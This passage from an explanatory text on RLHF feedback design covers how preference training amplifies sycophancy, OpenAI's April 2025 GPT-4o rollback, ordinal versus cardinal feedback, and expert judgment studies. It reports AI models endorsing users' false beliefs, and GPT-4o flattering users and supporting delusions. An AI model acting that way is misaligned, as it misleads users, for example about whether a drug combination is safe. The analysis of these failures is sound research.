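If raters prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time and the answers differ in no other way, the Bradley-Terry model scores the agreeing answer higher by log(55/45), or about 0.2 points. The ideal policy then multiplies the odds of agreeing by (55/45)^(1/β).

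| Penalty weight β | Chance that the trained policy agrees |
|---|---|
| Before training | 20% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 27% |
| 0.1 | 65% |
| 0.05 | 93% |

A 55–45 split among annotators can thus make a model near-certain to agree with a false and dangerous belief. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to endorse what a user says or implies even when it conflicts with the facts or sound judgment.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this result. Let A(y) be 1 if a response endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. For the ideal policy,

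change in the rate of agreement = Cov(A(y), e^(r(y)/β)) / Z

The covariance, taken over the starting policy's responses, measures whether agreeing responses tend to have higher exponential weights. Sycophancy increases exactly when agreeing responses have a higher average weight than correcting ones. The size of the change also depends on how mixed the starting policy's responses are. If the policy almost always corrects a particular mistake, training has little agreement to amplify.

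With a strong penalty, training favors the kind of response with the higher average score. With a weaker penalty, a few very high scores can matter more than the average. If every correction scores 1, while 95% of agreeing responses score 0 and the other 5% score 4, corrections score higher on average, and at β = 2 training reduces agreement from 20% to 17%. But at β = 1 agreement rises to 25%, because the exponential gives those few high-scoring responses so much weight. Best-of-N can have the same problem, since a large N selects from the top of the range.

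#### The condition on the data

Only comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one can show whether annotators are biased towards agreement. Shapira and colleagues measure this bias as the average, over such pairs, of the log-odds that annotators prefer the agreeing response. They prove that if preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model, agreeing responses get a higher average score than correcting ones exactly when this measure is positive. If preferences don't fit the model, the conclusion still holds when the bias is large enough compared with the model's error.

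The average score can favour a response type that loses most comparisons. Suppose people prefer the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and 1% of the time in the tenth, where agreeing would be obviously dangerous. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds are slightly negative, so the average score favours correction. The strong preference for correction in the dangerous pair outweighs the weak preference for agreement in the other nine. This is encouraging for medicine, provided the annotators can recognise the dangerous cases.

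Annotators may favour agreement because they find it kinder or because they share the user's mistake. If the second reason matters, the bias should be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, as Shapira and colleagues conjecture. This would apply more to Anthropic's crowdworkers than to OpenAI's annotators, who mostly judged answers to other people's prompts.

#### What the experiments found

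To see how often reward models score agreement above correction, the researchers wrote prompts from factual questions in which the user either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

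The reward models scored truthful responses higher on most prompts, but the exceptions are too common to ignore. The researchers had instructed a model to agree or to correct, so the resulting texts may differ from what a policy would write without such instructions.

A second experiment used best-of-N on ordinary responses. Sycophancy increased with N where the measured scores favoured agreement and decreased where they favoured correction. This is partly to be expected, since the same reward model both measured the bias and selected the responses. But the researchers had measured the bias on responses from a different model, so the result shows that it carries over from one model's responses to another's. They also found that a model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than the corresponding model with only supervised fine-tuning.

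#### A proposed correction

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score whenever a response endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents an increase is

λ = β log(m₁/m₀)

where m₁ and m₀ are the average values of e^(r/β) for agreeing and correcting responses. If the formula gives a negative number, no penalty is necessary. In the 55–45 example λ is 0.2, which exactly cancels the annotators' bias and keeps agreement at 20%. Of all the policies that are no more sycophantic than the starting one, this penalty produces the one closest to the ordinary RLHF solution, measured by KL divergence.

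The researchers didn't test the correction themselves but cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman, in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-N. A developer would need to detect both that the user's belief is false and that the response endorses it, and endorsement is often only implied. Training could also lead the policy to agree in ways the detector misses. The correction only stops sycophancy from growing, so the patient would still have a one-in-five chance of hearing that the combination is safe.

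### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that it supported delusions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

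According to OpenAI's two accounts, the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's automated tests mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy before release. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later called that the wrong decision.

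The cause is less certain. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that changes that looked beneficial individually may have combined to cause the problem. It believed these changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user ratings had probably amplified the shift. It had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. In its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said more simply that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

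Outside accounts sometimes present this with more certainty. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that OpenAI gave too much influence to immediate thumbs-up signals. That may well be right, but OpenAI didn't disclose how much weight the ratings had or publish a comparison with a model trained without them. Shapira and colleagues say the company's explanation is consistent with their theory, but note that the evidence linking RLHF to sycophancy is mostly observational.

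The ratings do fit their conjecture about who does the judging, since the person who rates a ChatGPT response usually wrote the prompt. The trial before release had the same weakness. It relied on users' ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so users who enjoyed being agreed with would have made a sycophantic model look like an improvement. OpenAI has since said it will let expert testers' concerns block a launch even when the numbers look good.

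## Rankings compared with ratings

Reinforcement learning uses the size of the gap between two scores, but a pairwise preference records only which response won, not by how much. The clinician strongly preferred the ibuprofen answer with the warning, because the warning could save someone's kidneys. Suppose she also compares two drafts of a patient's letter to an employer and mildly prefers the one with the warmer closing line. The dataset stores one win for each, so it can't show which prompt matters more if training can improve the model on only one of them.

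Pairwise preferences are *ordinal* feedback, which ranks responses without showing how much better one is than another. *Cardinal* feedback records how good a response is, or how much better it is than another, on a common scale.

### One dataset, two different goals

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no algorithm that uses only ordinal comparisons can always pick the model a developer likes best. To see why, suppose two models differ only on the clinician's two prompts. Model 1 gives the safer ibuprofen answer, and model 2 writes the better letter. A hospital would prefer model 1, and an office-software company might prefer model 2. But both would agree on which response to each prompt is better, so they would collect the same comparisons. An algorithm that uses only those comparisons has to treat the hospital and the company alike, so at least one of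 them can end up with the wrong model.

More comparisons don't help, because each one is between two responses to the same prompt. People could compare whole models instead, but Whitfill and Slocum think choosing between two real chatbots might take a labeler weeks. The theorem assumes that the developer's preferences between models meet conditions like von Neumann and Morgenstern's. It concerns a single developer's preferences, so it would hold even if annotators never disagreed.

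"Always" is a demanding standard, and the theorem doesn't show how often ordinal methods fail in practice. Whitfill and Slocum offer some evidence that training makes trade-offs between prompts. In a DPO run, the average loss fell, but the loss on 27 of 100 validation comparisons was higher at the end than at the start. Some of those increases could be ordinary overfitting.

The Bradley-Terry model infers how much better one response is than another from how often people choose it, but this doesn't distinguish small improvements from large ones when nearly everyone agrees. Whitfill and Slocum give two examples. In the first, the responses are identical except for an obvious spelling mistake. In the second, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous advice. The choice rates are close to 100% in both cases, so the model gives both improvements about the same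 value. Most pairs in real datasets also have only one label, so there is usually no choice rate to observe.

### How much rankings can lose

In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) ask how far a model trained on preference data can fall short of the best available model. They assume that a pretrained model already has a set of strategies for answering prompts, and that further training only changes which one it uses for each prompt. The model can't recognise the ideal strategy for every prompt, so it must use the same strategy for many prompts that look alike.

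In a made-up set of mathematics problems, 60% are of one kind and 40% are of another, and the model can't tell the two kinds apart. The numbers are the value of each strategy's answers.

| Strategy | First kind (60%) | Second kind (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick method X | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Quick method Y | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Careful method that checks its work | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The careful method is the best choice overall, but it never ranks first because one of the two quick methods, X or Y, always reaches the right answer more simply. If each pair of methods is compared equally often, X wins 60% of its comparisons on average, the careful method 50% and Y 40%. Ordinary RLHF ranks options by average win rate, so it would favour X.

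*Distortion* measures the loss as the average value of the best model training could have produced, divided by the average value of the model it did produce. Here that is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and a distortion of 1 would mean no loss. A better algorithm can't reliably avoid the problem, because every ranking would stay the same if the careful answers were worth 0.1 instead of 0.9, but X would then be the right choice.

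Zhao and colleagues treat the strategies as candidates in an election and the prompts as voters. They prove that for any pretrained model and any training algorithm, some set of values makes the distortion at least proportional to the square root of the number of strategies. This holds even with unlimited, error-free comparisons collected throughout training. The result requires far more possible prompts than strategies or internal representations of prompts. If the model in the example could distinguish the two kinds of problem, rankings would be enough to teach it to use X for one and Y for the other.

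The result describes a worst case. Nobody knows how to count the strategies in a real language model, so the theorem can't predict how much a particular developer loses by using rankings.

#### Can choice rates fill the gap?

Earlier work found that RLHF can learn the best policy if people choose less consistently when two responses are closer in value. Zhao and colleagues object that this result requires annotators' inconsistency to follow a particular formula, and developers can't check whether it does. They also show that a small change to the formula prevents RLHF from learning the best policy.

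Suppose that what the developer wants to maximise is a response's Bradley-Terry strength, not its score, which is the logarithm of the strength. Choice rates then reveal only ratios. Two responses worth 0.9 and 0.3 produce a 75% choice rate, and so do two responses worth 0.009 and 0.003, although much more is at stake in the first pair. Under this version, the worst-case distortion grows in proportion to the number of strategies, not just its square root. (Part of the difference is that this second theorem lets some prompts matter more than others, while the first holds even if each prompt's values add up to 1.)

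A little cardinal feedback removes most of the loss. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2021 result about elections in which distortion stays below a constant if the number of cardinal questions grows with the square of the logarithm of the number of candidates. Going from 100 to 10,000 strategies would raise the lower bound for rankings tenfold, but the number of questions only fourfold. But the election result counts questions per voter, so by this analogy someone would have to answer that many about every prompt. Zhao and colleagues suggest that annotators could flag especially poor responses or state how strong a preference is.

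They also suggest telling annotators to record a tie unless one response is significantly better. On every problem in the mathematics example, the careful method would then tie with the better quick method and beat the other. This works only where a rough distinction between success and failure is enough.

#### Why reasoning may suffer more than style

Zhao and colleagues think this explains why RLHF worked well for teaching models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, but less well for reasoning. A polite tone improves the answer to almost any prompt, so a model with good style also wins most individual comparisons. Good reasoning often depends on caution, such as *backtracking* to an earlier step to check or correct it. This takes longer and is usually unnecessary. Gemini 2.0 Pro classified the vast majority of the backtracking in DeepSeek R1's answers as serving no purpose.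 Backtracking can still be useful, because a model can't detect its mistakes before checking.

To test whether annotators would penalise this caution, the researchers took 50 mathematics and reasoning questions and found two correct answers to each, one with backtracking and one without. They used Gemini 2.0 Pro in place of a human annotator, and it chose the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases, whether it was given OpenAI's published instructions for annotators or a brief request to pick the better response.

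Since both answers were always correct, the test left out the cases where backtracking turns a wrong answer into a right one. In real data, those cases would favour backtracking, though each would still count as only one win. Mathematics also has verifiable rewards, so developers don't need annotators to teach it. The argument matters more for tasks such as research reports or trip planning, where an expert may have to judge the result.

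### Asking what an improvement is worth

The usual five-point rating scale wouldn't solve the clinician's problem. She could give full marks to both the safe ibuprofen answer and the well-written letter, since each is as helpful as it could be. Ratings have to be comparable across prompts, and each step on the scale needs a definite meaning. Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked people for the most they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one, a method economists call *willingness to pay*.

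Five labelers, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, gave more than 25,000 judgments on responses from Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's released data. No money changed hands. The labelers reported that each judgment took about 6–10% longer than just choosing a winner. Some of the data used an alternative scale, on which a reference improvement was worth 1. On a small separate set, labelers agreed about 67% of the time.

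If *w* is the stated payment, the reward model minimises

loss = (r_better − r_worse − w)²

Unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, this loss stops pushing the two scores apart once their difference equals the payment. Whitfill and Slocum also used DPO's implied scores in this loss to train the policy directly, and compared this method with ordinary DPO in three experiments.

Labelers judged responses to three prompts, then chose between two models that differed only on those prompts. The cardinal method favoured the model they preferred in 90% of 401 cases, and ordinary DPO did so in 83%. This is the most direct test of the theorem, and it suggests that knowing which response people prefer is usually enough, but that knowing how strongly they prefer it helps. The difference may look larger than it really is, because the researchers tried several versions of the set-up in a pilot and expanded the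 one that looked promising.

In a test with simulated labels, another reward model supplied the exact size of each preference. The cardinal method produced responses with a 50% higher average reward, and did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. This shows how useful accurate sizes would be, but people can't provide such precise amounts.

In the test with real labels and a real chatbot, both methods ranked held-out pairs correctly only about half the time (51.6% for the cardinal method and 51.1% for DPO). When pairs were weighted by the stated payment, the cardinal method scored 56.7% and DPO 52.8%. The cardinal method also did better on pairs that Claude 3.7 Sonnet classified as differing in substance (47.2% against 44.8%), but worse on those it classified as differing in style (55.6% against 66.7%). On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that measures wins against GPT-4,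 the cardinal method won 5.9% of comparisons and DPO won 3.8%.

The chatbot results fit the theory, since the cardinal method gave up some accuracy on style for accuracy on substance. But both figures for substance are below 50%, so neither model had learned to recognise the better answer in the cases that mattered most. The results also depended heavily on the strength of the KL penalty, β. With β at 0.01, the cardinal method's unweighted accuracy was 65%, against 50% for DPO, and with β at 0.25 both fell to 34%. Whitfill and Slocum report no significance tests for this experiment.

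### Why developers have preferred comparisons

People use rating scales differently. Suppose one answer about ibuprofen includes a needed warning and another omits it. If a lenient clinician gives the answer without the warning 4 out of 5 and a strict colleague gives the other answer 3, the worse answer gets the higher score, though either clinician would have ranked the two correctly. When one person compares two responses, their strictness affects both and cancels out.

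Payments have the same problem, because $5 means more to some people than to others. Whitfill and Slocum divided each labeler's figures by their standard deviation, so that everyone's payments had the same spread. This removes differences in generosity, but it would also remove a real difference if one labeler's prompts were more important than another's.

In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, a study of simulated robots, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) point out that raters' standards can also change over time. A clumsy walk may look good when every other robot is falling over, but poor once some have learned to run. Their method lets the rating categories change during training, so people can distinguish several kinds of bad behaviour early on, and those categories later merge into one.

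Kharyal and colleagues nevertheless defend ratings, which can record that both behaviours in a pair are poor when a comparison can't. Participants in their study reported a low mental workload when rating, though their ratings varied considerably from person to person. The method uses only the order of the ratings. At each training step, it takes one example from each category, such as "bad", "neutral" and "good", and trains the reward model to rank them correctly. It is more robust because it doesn't assume that the gap between bad and neutral is as large as the gap between neutral and good. But it also discards the sizes of those gaps, which are needed according to both impossibility results.

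### The same responses, rated and compared

Studies that favour one format often use different prompts and responses for each, so it is hard to tell whether the format caused the difference. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference* collected both ratings and rankings for the same responses. Annotators first rated each of two responses on a five-point scale for helpfulness and several other qualities. They then chose the better response and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. They couldn't record a tie, but could reject both responses as invalid.

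Preferences correlated closely (0.90) with differences in helpfulness ratings. The correlation would probably be lower if the two were collected separately, since the same people had just given the ratings when they stated their preferences. But when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time, which suggests that comparisons can pick up differences too small to show on a five-point scale.

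The researchers trained reward models on each format and tested them on the original RewardBench.

| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Preferences, ignoring strength | 91.5 |
| Preferences, with stronger ones counting for more | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then preferences weighted by strength | 93.7 |

A further adjustment to the combined model's weights raised its score to 94.1. *HelpSteer2-Preference* concludes that the format matters little as long as training uses all the information in it. The evidence is modest, because the scores are within about two points of each other on a benchmark where models already scored close to the maximum. The benchmark also compares only responses to the same prompt, so it can't show whether either format captures which prompts matter most.

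The formats differ more in how developers can use the scores. A model trained on ratings gives scores that usually fall between 0 and 4 and have a stated meaning, so a developer can discard every response that scores below 3. The final preference-trained model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7, which are meaningful only when compared with the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

It isn't clear whether annotators agree more on rankings or on ratings. On a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their raw preferences scored 0.49. This score rose to 0.88, above the 0.79 for helpfulness ratings, but only after the researchers kept the three most similar judgments of each pair and excluded pairs with wide disagreement or no overall winner.

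### Grades and ties as training data

A graded preference lies between a ranking and a rating. Anthropic's eight-button interface collected grades, and so did Meta for its Llama 3 models. But Meta then treated "significantly better" and "better" as the same and discarded the two weaker grades, according to Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*. Developers who keep the grades can use them in several ways:

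| Method | Effect of a stronger grade |
|---|---|
| Margin | The winner has to lead by more points |
| Scaling | The comparison counts two or three times as much |
| Soft label | The winner gets a higher target probability, such as 95% instead of 75% |
| Learned thresholds | The score gap has to fall in a higher range, and training sets the boundaries |

The first three methods need numbers that the developer makes up. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, propose learning thresholds instead. Suppose the thresholds for "slightly better", "better" and "much better" are 0.5, 1.5 and 3. If two responses' scores differ by 2 points, the higher-scoring one has about a 20% chance of being graded "slightly better", 35% "better" and 27% "much better". The remaining 18% covers a tie or a preference for the other response. Training adjusts the scores and thresholds together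 to make the annotators' actual grades as likely as possible.

With Llama-3.1-8B and NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 data, this method made 35% fewer errors on RewardBench than the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. When it ranked the wrong response first, the average gap between the scores was 87% smaller. The smaller gap may partly reflect a difference in scale, since the method includes a penalty that keeps the thresholds, and hence the scores, from growing. The best version of the method had a higher average than all three older ways of using grades in only seven of the twelve combinations of benchmark, dataset and base model. The method was robust to miscalibrated annotators, and shifting every label by one grade barely changed its RewardBench score.

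Liu and colleagues use soft labels, and suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response. A tie becomes 50%. They tested this with labels simulated by a large reward model. A small Llama model trained on simple wins and losses scored 76.7% on RewardBench. Adding ties raised this to 80.2%, and using five grades raised it to 81.0%, so most of the gain came from adding ties. In a second experiment, varying the share of ties had small and inconsistent effects on RewardBench accuracy, except that training only on ties failed completely. A reward model can fit such data perfectly by giving every response the same score.

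Real annotators' grades may be less useful than simulated ones. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tested several signs of preference strength on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of responses. Its method ranks comparisons by apparent strength and trains the reward model to give stronger ones larger score gaps. The method can compare signals within one annotator's judgments, so it doesn't matter if one person is generally quicker or more emphatic than another.

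Agreement among the four annotators was the most useful signal, raising accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 percentage points over the Bradley-Terry baseline. Annotators' own statements that a preference was "slight" or "clear" added only 0.6 points, which wasn't statistically significant, and response times didn't help. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the annotators' other tasks, such as writing justifications, may have obscured any link between response time and strength of preference.

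However, agreement measures how many people prefer a response, not how much the choice matters. All four annotators might pick the response without a spelling mistake, even if the mistake matters little. Liu and colleagues' definition of "slightly better" has the same limitation. These methods can improve a reward model's accuracy, but they don't answer Whitfill and Slocum's objection.

### When finer scales are worth the trouble

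If several people rate the same item, a developer also has to decide how to combine their ratings. Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, compared a form of averaging with a small neural network that learned how to combine individual answers. They asked 39 crowdworkers in Thailand 1,020 questions about social attitudes, each on an 11-point scale. Both methods used the answers of some of 20 workers to predict how the other 19 had answered.

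The network hardly helped when answers were reduced to yes or no, needing about 17 people to match the average of 18 people's answers. On a five-point scale it needed only about 10, or 44% fewer, and on the full 11-point scale it needed 54% fewer. The network can learn more about how each person rates from a finer scale. For example, if a worker who usually gives very low scores gives a middling one, others will probably score the item highly. Averaging doesn't use this information, and yes-or-no answers are too coarse to reveal it.

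For a task closer to RLHF, predicting which side of the scale people would choose, the saving on five-point answers was 29%. The network needs its own training data, which reduces the benefit. Kagrecha and colleagues calculate that a project with 10,000 questions and 20 raters per question could use 160,000 scores instead of 200,000, a saving of 20%.

The workers reported their own attitudes rather than judging AI responses, and each answered every question. RLHF annotators usually judge only a small part of the data, and a comparison with a single label leaves nothing to combine. A hospital that had the same ten clinicians rate every answer could benefit much more, especially if some were consistently stricter than others.

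## Whether rankings or explanations better capture expert judgment

Neither a rating nor a comparison records that the clinician chose her ibuprofen answer for its kidney warning.

On one view, this discards the most valuable part of her judgment. Many people might have picked the same answer because it was short, but her reason rests on medical knowledge and applies to other drugs and other patients. Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, object that a win-or-loss label doesn't show what makes one answer better than another. A stated reason can also indicate what didn't matter. In an example from *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, someone who says they prefer a mushroom for its colour and shape implies that its weight doesn't matter to them, whereas the choice alone would leave open which of the three mattered.

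The opposite view is that much expertise is *tacit*, meaning that experts can't put it into words. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, trace the idea to the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, suggest that experienced lawyers may recognise persuasive force or strategic judgment in a document without being able to list in advance what they are looking for. If so, a lawyer's list of reasons will be incomplete, and her choice may be better evidence of what she knows.

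An expert's choice between two documents can identify the better one without showing why it is better, but a model trained on thousands of choices may infer reasons that no single choice reveals. There are therefore three separate questions: whether rankings identify the better work, whether experts can explain why they prefer it, and whether a model can infer their reasons from many rankings.

### Comparing work instead of marking it

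Education researchers have long studied the same problem in essay marking. A rubric gives every mark a stated basis, but an essay may have merits that the rubric's author didn't anticipate. A marker's overall impression can also influence the scores for individual criteria (a halo effect). In *comparative judgment*, markers read two essays and pick the better one, and a statistical model turns many such choices into a ranking.

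Yang and colleagues cite studies in which comparative judgment made marking complex work more reliable and less demanding. But high reliability shows only that markers agree, which may be because they all respond to the same surface features. A 2020 study of second-language writing by Sims and colleagues found that novice and experienced markers could be about equally reliable and valid when they compared work. This also casts some doubt on the tacit view, because novices should have done worse if comparisons succeeded mainly by drawing on tacit expertise.

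Yang and colleagues tested the two methods on legal work. They recruited 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience and took 30 tasks from a private collection that the legal AI company Harvey built to represent work at large firms. One task was to draft counterarguments to a summary judgment brief, and another was to revise an indemnification clause in the client's favour. The researchers prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write documents that were "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" on six qualities at once, including precision, completeness and nuance. This gave them an intended order to check the lawyers' judgments against.

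For each task, a lawyer received one document at each level, then either compared all three pairs or scored each document with a rubric that legal experts had written for that task. No lawyer used both methods on the same task. The lawyers made 1,530 comparisons and gave 1,539 rubric scores.

| | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Pairs in the intended order (chance is 50%) | 66.9% | 54.2% |
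| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |
| Pairs in order, lawyers with up to 3 years' experience | 74.6% | 64.9% |
| Pairs in order, lawyers with 20 years or more | 55.7% | 50.6% |
| Pairs in order, Claude Opus 4.8 as judge | 89.0% | 46.5% |

A rank correlation of 1 means the lawyers' order matched the intended one exactly, and random orders would average 0. The researchers calculated it for each task after pooling the lawyers' judgments, about 17 for each pair of quality levels. Pooling makes modest accuracy look much better. If each judgment is right 67% of the time and mistakes are independent, a majority vote of 17 judgments is right about 93% of the time. RLHF data usually has one judgment per pair, so the 67% better reflects the quality of each label, though a reward model can average out some errors across similar pairs.

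Pooling helps rubrics less if the criteria miss the differences between documents. In about three-quarters of the criterion-by-criterion comparisons, the better and worse documents received the same number of points. The criteria were still relevant, as 80% of a sample of 84 matched one of the six qualities the researchers had varied, mostly completeness. But a yes-or-no criterion can't separate two documents that both cover a point, even if one covers it much better.

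The lawyers were also applying rubrics that Harvey's experts had written before these documents existed. The lawyers could add comments but didn't have to. So the study compares a lawyer's own choice with her use of someone else's checklist, and can't show how well her own explanation would have captured her judgment.

### How much of the advantage was length

In 99.3% of the pairs, the document meant to be better was also longer. Always picking the longer document would have recovered the intended order far more often than the lawyers did, and it would have matched the lawyers' choices about two times in three.

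To test the effect of length, Yang and colleagues had 12 of the lawyers make 300 more comparisons. They kept each excellent document and had Claude write a new version of the weaker one. The weaker documents had originally been shorter than the excellent ones, and the new versions were longer by about the same margin. The excellent document's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

The researchers then assumed that being longer had helped the excellent document exactly as much as being shorter now hurt it, and that nothing else had changed. Writing *L* for the effect of length and *Q* for everything else,

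before: 50% + Q + L = 70.3%

after: 50% + Q − L = 43.7%

which gives L = 13.3 points and Q = 7.0 points. So about 66% of the advantage above chance went with length, though the uncertainty runs from roughly 44% to 94%. With length balanced, the excellent document would win about 57% of the time. That is close to the rubrics' 54%, but the researchers didn't run the length test on rubrics, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

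The lawyers weren't necessarily wrong to favour longer documents. A legal memo that covers more exceptions is longer and often better, and completeness was one of the six qualities in the instructions. A typical excellent document was twice as long as the intermediate one, so reversing their lengths meant making the intermediate version about three times its original length. The new version may have contained enough extra analysis to deserve some of its wins.

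The intended order is an imperfect standard because it reflects what the researchers told Claude to do. When GPT-5.4 checked the levels, it preferred the excellent document to the good one only 69 times out of 100. The researchers kept the differences subtle to avoid trivial comparisons, so a lawyer who preferred the "good" document may have been right. Real legal work also tends to have mixed strengths, and a brief might be deep but imprecise. The researchers found a similar gap between the methods when they tried such mixed documents, but only GPT-5.4 judged them.

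The advantage of comparisons was smallest for the most senior lawyers, at about 5 percentage points. It should have been largest for them if comparisons did better by capturing tacit expertise. Only seven lawyers had 20 or more years of experience and only three had up to three years, so the pattern may be chance. Senior lawyers may also care less about length, or may want something other than what the instructions described as excellent. But all eight AI judges in the study also did better with comparisons, which suggests that comparing two documents is easier than scoring one against a list.

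Comparisons did at least as well as these rubrics at identifying the better document, and in less than half the time. Some of the time saved may have come from shortcuts such as checking length, since the slower half of the comparisons matched the intended order more often than the faster half (71% against 65%). Yang and colleagues didn't train a model on either kind of judgment, so their results don't show which would make the better reward.

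### What experts can say about their choices

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. On this account, people explain a choice with a plausible theory of what should have influenced it, and their explanation is correct only if that theory happens to be right. The participants in Wu's experiment, who fluently defended answers they had rejected, seem to fit this account.

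Critics replied that the argument never defined the processes that people supposedly can't report. A reanalysis of one supporting experiment found clear evidence that people did have access to those processes. The critics thought it more useful to ask when people can report their reasons. Timing appears to matter, because in later experiments, people who described their thinking only after finishing a task forgot or made up a substantial part of it.

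What people are asked to describe also matters. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed PRISM, in which 1,396 crowdworkers said how important seven qualities were to them and then rated 29,347 AI responses. People who gave a quality high priority didn't, on average, give more weight to the textual feature meant to represent it, such as cautious phrases for safety. They did give higher ratings to models that *other* participants considered strong on that quality. Their priorities therefore did reflect their overall impressions, but gave little clue to which features of the text produced them.

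Response length, which the survey never mentioned, had the strongest association with ratings. Specific written comments were more informative about it. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. The participants were members of the public, and the researchers' detection rules missed most such requests. Still, the same difference may hold for experts. A clinician's comment that an answer should have mentioned the kidneys probably reveals more about her choices than a statement that she values safety.

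People can also overstate how many features they consider. *Moral Change or Noise?*, a 2025 comparison of people's reports with their choices, found that participants who used very few features in their decisions still reported relatively more features as relevant.

Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, looked for the same gap in nine experts, three language-technology researchers and six people from the IT industry. The experts scored patent-based business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and market size. They then filled in a questionnaire about their background and their criteria for each quality, and explained their scores for some example proposals.

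The researchers then tried to make a language model predict each expert's scores. They used *model editing*, which makes targeted changes to a model's parameters while leaving most of its behaviour alone. With a few scored examples and the expert's background, the edited model gave the expert's exact score between 20% and 39% of the time. Adding the expert's stated criteria lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 13.3 percentage points for seven of the nine experts, raised it for one and made no difference for the other. After adding the experts' explanations as well, the researchers found that accuracy was still lower for seven of the nine than with background alone.

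Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that expert judgment is partly tacit. There are several other explanations:

- **Chance.** If the criteria made no real difference, at least seven of the eight changes would still go in the same direction about 7% of the time.
- **The model.** Llama-3.1-8B is a small model from 2024. Before any editing, its scores were off by two points or more in over half of cases. A stronger model might make much better use of the same criteria.
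- **The editing method.** Researchers mostly use model editing to change facts, such as who holds an office. It may be a poor way to teach a scoring rule, however clear the rule is. The study didn't test the simpler option of giving the model the criteria in its prompt.
- **The questionnaire.** The experts wrote down their criteria after they had scored the proposals, so they may have been rationalising. Criteria that they wrote while scoring might have been more accurate.

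The experts weren't consistent either. When they rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of their scores were the same, and the rest had moved by one point. An expert trying to reproduce her own earlier scores would therefore have done about as well as the best edited model. Even a complete description of her criteria could not make up for that inconsistency.

The results don't favour learning from judgments alone either. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on each expert's scores without explanations, it matched between 22% and 46% of the scores. The study had no rankings, so we can't tell from it whether rankings would have worked better. It gives some reason to doubt that a developer can replace an expert's judgments with a general statement of her criteria, especially one she wrote after making the judgments.

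### Recovering the reasons from many choices

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) develop a way to extract readable reasons from preference data. They turn each response in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one embedding from the other. A small network called a sparse autoencoder learns to describe each difference using about four of 32 possible features. A language model then reads examples and names each feature, such as "uses emojis" or "refuses user's request". A regression estimates how much each feature affects the chance that a response is preferred, after allowing for length.

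Across seven datasets, these features captured on average 67% of what an ordinary reward model could predict beyond chance. Annotators had also written 5,000 explanations, which the method never used. An AI judge found that at least one of the four active features matched the annotator's explanation in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four features picked at random. A learner can therefore recover many of the reasons people give. Since people's explanations are sometimes wrong, a match doesn't prove that the feature drove the choice.

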